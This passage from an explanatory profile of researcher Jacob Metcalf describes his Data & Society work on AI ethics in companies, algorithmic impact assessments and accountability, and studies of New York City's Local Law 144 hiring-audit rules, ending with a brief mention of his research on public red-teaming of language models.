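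Moss and Metcalf answered the charge more directly in Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* (2020). They distinguish four things people mean by "ethics" in technology: moral justice, a company's values, legal risk, and compliance. Critics outside a company usually want justice, which its staff are least equipped to deliver. Inside the company, ethics often means documentation, testing, and review. Moss and Metcalf concede that these procedures, and the publicity around them, can hide the need for larger changes, but argue that a company needs the procedures to turn demands for justice into goals that someone can achieve and answer for.

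This is a reasonable defense of having procedures, and also a convenient one for a consultant who helps companies build them. An outsider can't use it to judge which companies are using them in good faith. At the Stanford seminar, the two suggested that governments could require some of this work, for instance by making companies that automate decisions explain how they prevent bias.

Later research and events support their doubts about relying on individuals. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with ethics workers, found that they had to use persuasion and diplomacy to bring about change because their companies' structures had not changed. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts how Google fired Timnit Gebru in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. In 2023 Microsoft laid off one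 of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved staff into product teams. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software development, describes employers who encouraged excessive data collection or put accessibility aside to save money. It also cites earlier research in which fairness work depended on individual advocates and company culture undermined it.

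## Impact assessment, the AI on the Ground program and his present role

If an ethics owner has limited power inside a company, someone outside it must be able to demand changes. Metcalf worked on this problem in Data & Society's AI on the Ground program, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish led before him. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, her team asked who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable when AI is used outside the research laboratory. Her fieldwork ranged from the Air Force to emergency healthcare.

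Elish still listed Data & Society as her employer in a March 2021 paper, but by May, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) listed her at Google. It is unclear exactly when Metcalf took over. Data & Society (2023) called him the program's director in May 2023, and its *Contributions to the Field* (2024) still did in October 2024. His current Data & Society profile describes him only as a former senior researcher with the program. He may have returned to a research post before he left, or the profile may omit the directorship.

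### Impacts and harms

Around 2020, several governments and advocacy groups proposed algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organization identifies and documents a system's effects so that someone can hold it responsible for them. The proposals were modeled on environmental law, which makes developers study a project's effects on land and water before they build it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh and Elish compared the proposals with assessments in older fields and found two weaknesses.

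In impact assessment, an impact is estimated rather than observed directly. An assessor estimates, for example, how much pollution a river will contain if a factory opens, and compares this with the level if it doesn't. The harm that people care about is different, such as a child falling ill or a farmer's crops becoming inedible. To connect the measurement to the harm, a chemist has to know how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician what it does to the body, and a psychologist how exposed children learn. The impact is therefore a proxy for the harm, and people have to agree on which proxy to use. They can choose badly, as when regulators permitted levels of lead that later turned out to damage children's cognition and behavior.

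Metcalf and colleagues use the term "co-construction" for the way measures and the institutions that rely on them shape each other. They mean that someone decided what would count as an impact, not that impacts are imaginary. The idea draws partly on Barad, as did "co-constitutive" in the grizzly paper.

The other weakness concerns who receives the assessment. The authors take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. In environmental assessment, the developer is the actor and a government agency is the forum. In a human rights assessment, a company usually hires a consultant and decides what to do about the findings itself, so it acts as its own forum. Companies in that position tend to decide for themselves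 what the rules require.

Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar had both weaknesses. In 2018 the company worked with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, after critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The consultants measured effects on the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One "actual impact" on the right to security was that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report left out the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide only twice, both times when describing something helpful Facebook had done or could do.

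The assessment also came after the violence, and no outside body could order Facebook to act on its findings. Facebook did remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including that of its commander-in-chief, which the authors attribute partly to the assessment and partly to public pressure. So an assessment can do some good without a formal forum, particularly if the company publishes it, as Facebook unusually did, but Facebook still chose which changes to make.

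The early rules for algorithms had similar gaps. Canada's government asked its agencies to fill in a scored questionnaire, with questions such as whether the stakes of a decision were very high, but did not require them to explain how their systems worked. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have required companies to assess their systems but let them keep the results private.

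The same five authors developed the comparison in a longer report, *Assembling Accountability* (2021), with Moss as lead author. Its main addition was a practical framework. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the Public Interest* describes it as a way for regulators, advocates and companies to judge whether an existing or proposed assessment regime is likely to work.

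### The public and the courts

A regulator can also fail, because it depends on companies for information and may come to share their priorities over time. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) therefore add a third party to Bovens's actor and forum, the public, which must be able to hold the forum to account.

In American environmental law, the public does this largely through the courts. Opponents of a project can argue that an assessment ignored an effect on them or used poor methods, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful design. Judges often ask whether the agency followed the proper procedure and avoid settling the science. That makes the assessment documents valuable to people who want to challenge a decision.

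People who want to challenge an algorithm have a harder time, because a US federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing". The plaintiff must show that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete harm, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) and *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court made it hard to sue over a fear of future harm or a breach of procedure alone.

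Algorithmic harms fit these rules poorly, since they often begin with data about a whole population and reach individuals one at a time. Robert Williams could sue over the Detroit police's use of facial recognition because officers had wrongly arrested him, but he could not have sued over the biased data behind such systems. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. When Black video creators sued YouTube for restricting their content, the court dismissed their discrimination claim for lack of evidence that YouTube had intended to discriminate. Metcalf and colleagues argue that nobody could properly test the claim without documents on how YouTube flagged videos.

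They want new laws to give the public access to assessments and standing to contest them. They are encouraged by the example of drivers in Europe who used data protection law to make the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola disclose data about the drivers' work.

The paper also describes a serious obstacle to its proposal. Companies can be liable for dangers they knew about, so they have a reason not to look for them. More lawsuits would strengthen that reason, unless the law also required companies to investigate and publish what they found. Metcalf soon had a chance to study a law intended to do this.

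### The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab

Metcalf founded the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) at Data & Society, which launched it on May 10, 2023. He told Semafor that the lab would probably focus on high-stakes uses such as hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. Its main purpose was to develop and test assessment methods with outside partners, so that technology companies would not be the only ones deciding how to evaluate their products. Publishing assessments was secondary. Data & Society acknowledged at the launch that an assessment does not prevent harm by itself, but argued that it gives people a documented starting point for debate.

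Tamara Kneese became project director that July, joining Metcalf, Singh and Meg Young, a specialist in participatory research who now leads the lab. Its researchers try to carry out assessments in the places that would use a system, with the people it would affect. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, the lab's own account of its method, reports that these pilots exposed flawed assumptions and helped anticipate failures. The lab has since released a toolkit for others to try, along with *Gear Shift*, a publication on community input into public-sector technology.

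One of the lab's first case studies was New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. These audits test whether an automated tool's results differ by sex or race. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

### How Local Law 144 works

The law covers employers in the city that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool, and they must post the results on their website. They must also tell applicants that they use it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

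The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio can prompt scrutiny, but the ratio alone cannot establish whether a tool discriminates.

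Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can keep using it as long as the employer publishes the score. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, which would lead employers to demand fairer tools.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 to find out whether this was happening. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. One reason was its definition of a covered tool. After industry lobbying, the city limited the law to tools that replace human judgment or "substantially assist" it, which roughly means that the tool's output counts for more than anything else in the decision. No known product replaced human judgment completely, so whether the law applied depended almost entirely on how much weight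 an employer said it gave the output, and two employers using identical software could have different duties.

The auditors also struggled to get data, because the law puts its obligations on employers while the vendors that build the tools hold much of the information. They disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Many considered the four-fifths rule flawed, but most said they had to deal with it because their clients worried about it. The interviews give a good account of the work, though some auditors with published reports declined to take part. Of Metcalf's two papers on the law at the 2024 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), *Auditing Work* and *Null Compliance*, only the first won a Best Paper Award, according to ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*.

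### "Null compliance"

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at the law from the applicant's side. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

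| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. These figures do not give a citywide rate. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers' sampling list also included employers already known to have posted audits, which probably raised the count.

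Wright and colleagues explain why outsiders cannot know how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. Such an employer may not use an automated tool, may use one but have decided that the law does not apply, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and kept the results private or posted them where no one can find them. If a notice is missing, the employer may have emailed it to applicants. Some of these cases are violations and some are not, but they look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

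The published results also looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers most likely publish good results and withhold bad ones, though the study could not prove this. The fine for withholding an audit is at most $547,500 a year on the authors' reading, while a poor result could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case.

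Metcalf and his co-authors had described this obstacle in 2022. Companies have a reason not to publish documents that help the public to sue them, and New York left employers enough discretion to withhold them. The law also lacked a strong forum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants could rarely tell whether they had grounds for one.

Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however employers say they use it. They also want employers to file audits in one public repository, and suggest a minimum acceptable ratio. They still see some value in the law because it made employers consider whether they needed these tools. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

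More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024. Enforcement remained weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's work "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticized how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among them, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department has promised to enforce the law more actively. The Comptroller's findings suggest that the department could have caught more violations even under the existing rules, so the law's wording was only part of the problem.

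### Red-teaming, public participation and the handover

Metcalf has more recently studied what ordinary people can contribute to testing AI. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. In *Scaling Up Mischief* (2024), he and Singh considered whether a large and varied group of users could use their collective mischievousness to expose the risks of language models. His work since then includes *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* and *Experimental Publics*, which is about the public's role in evaluating generative AI. By the standard of the 2021 paper, such exercises are limited because the developer decides whether to fix the faults volunteers find, unless someone else has the power to insist. In June 2025, Metcalf and Young introduced a series in Tech Policy Press on technology billionaires and what the two writers saw as an anti-democratic agenda, according to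 Young's posts on Lightnews (2025).

Singh, who also co-wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers, now directs AI on the Ground. He has a doctorate in STS from Cornell, where he wrote his dissertation on Aadhaar, India's biometric identification system. He is studying how AI tools change reasoning and standards of evidence in the sciences, according to Data & Society's page *Ranjit Singh*.

Metcalf remains an affiliate of Data & Society and a co-principal investigator of the CLIMATE Hub, an NSF-funded project on community-led measurement of AI's impacts. The institute lists two forthcoming projects, one on how city governments buy AI and the other on AI, climate and wildfires in California. It does not describe the business of Eloso Intelligence, the company he founded and helps run.
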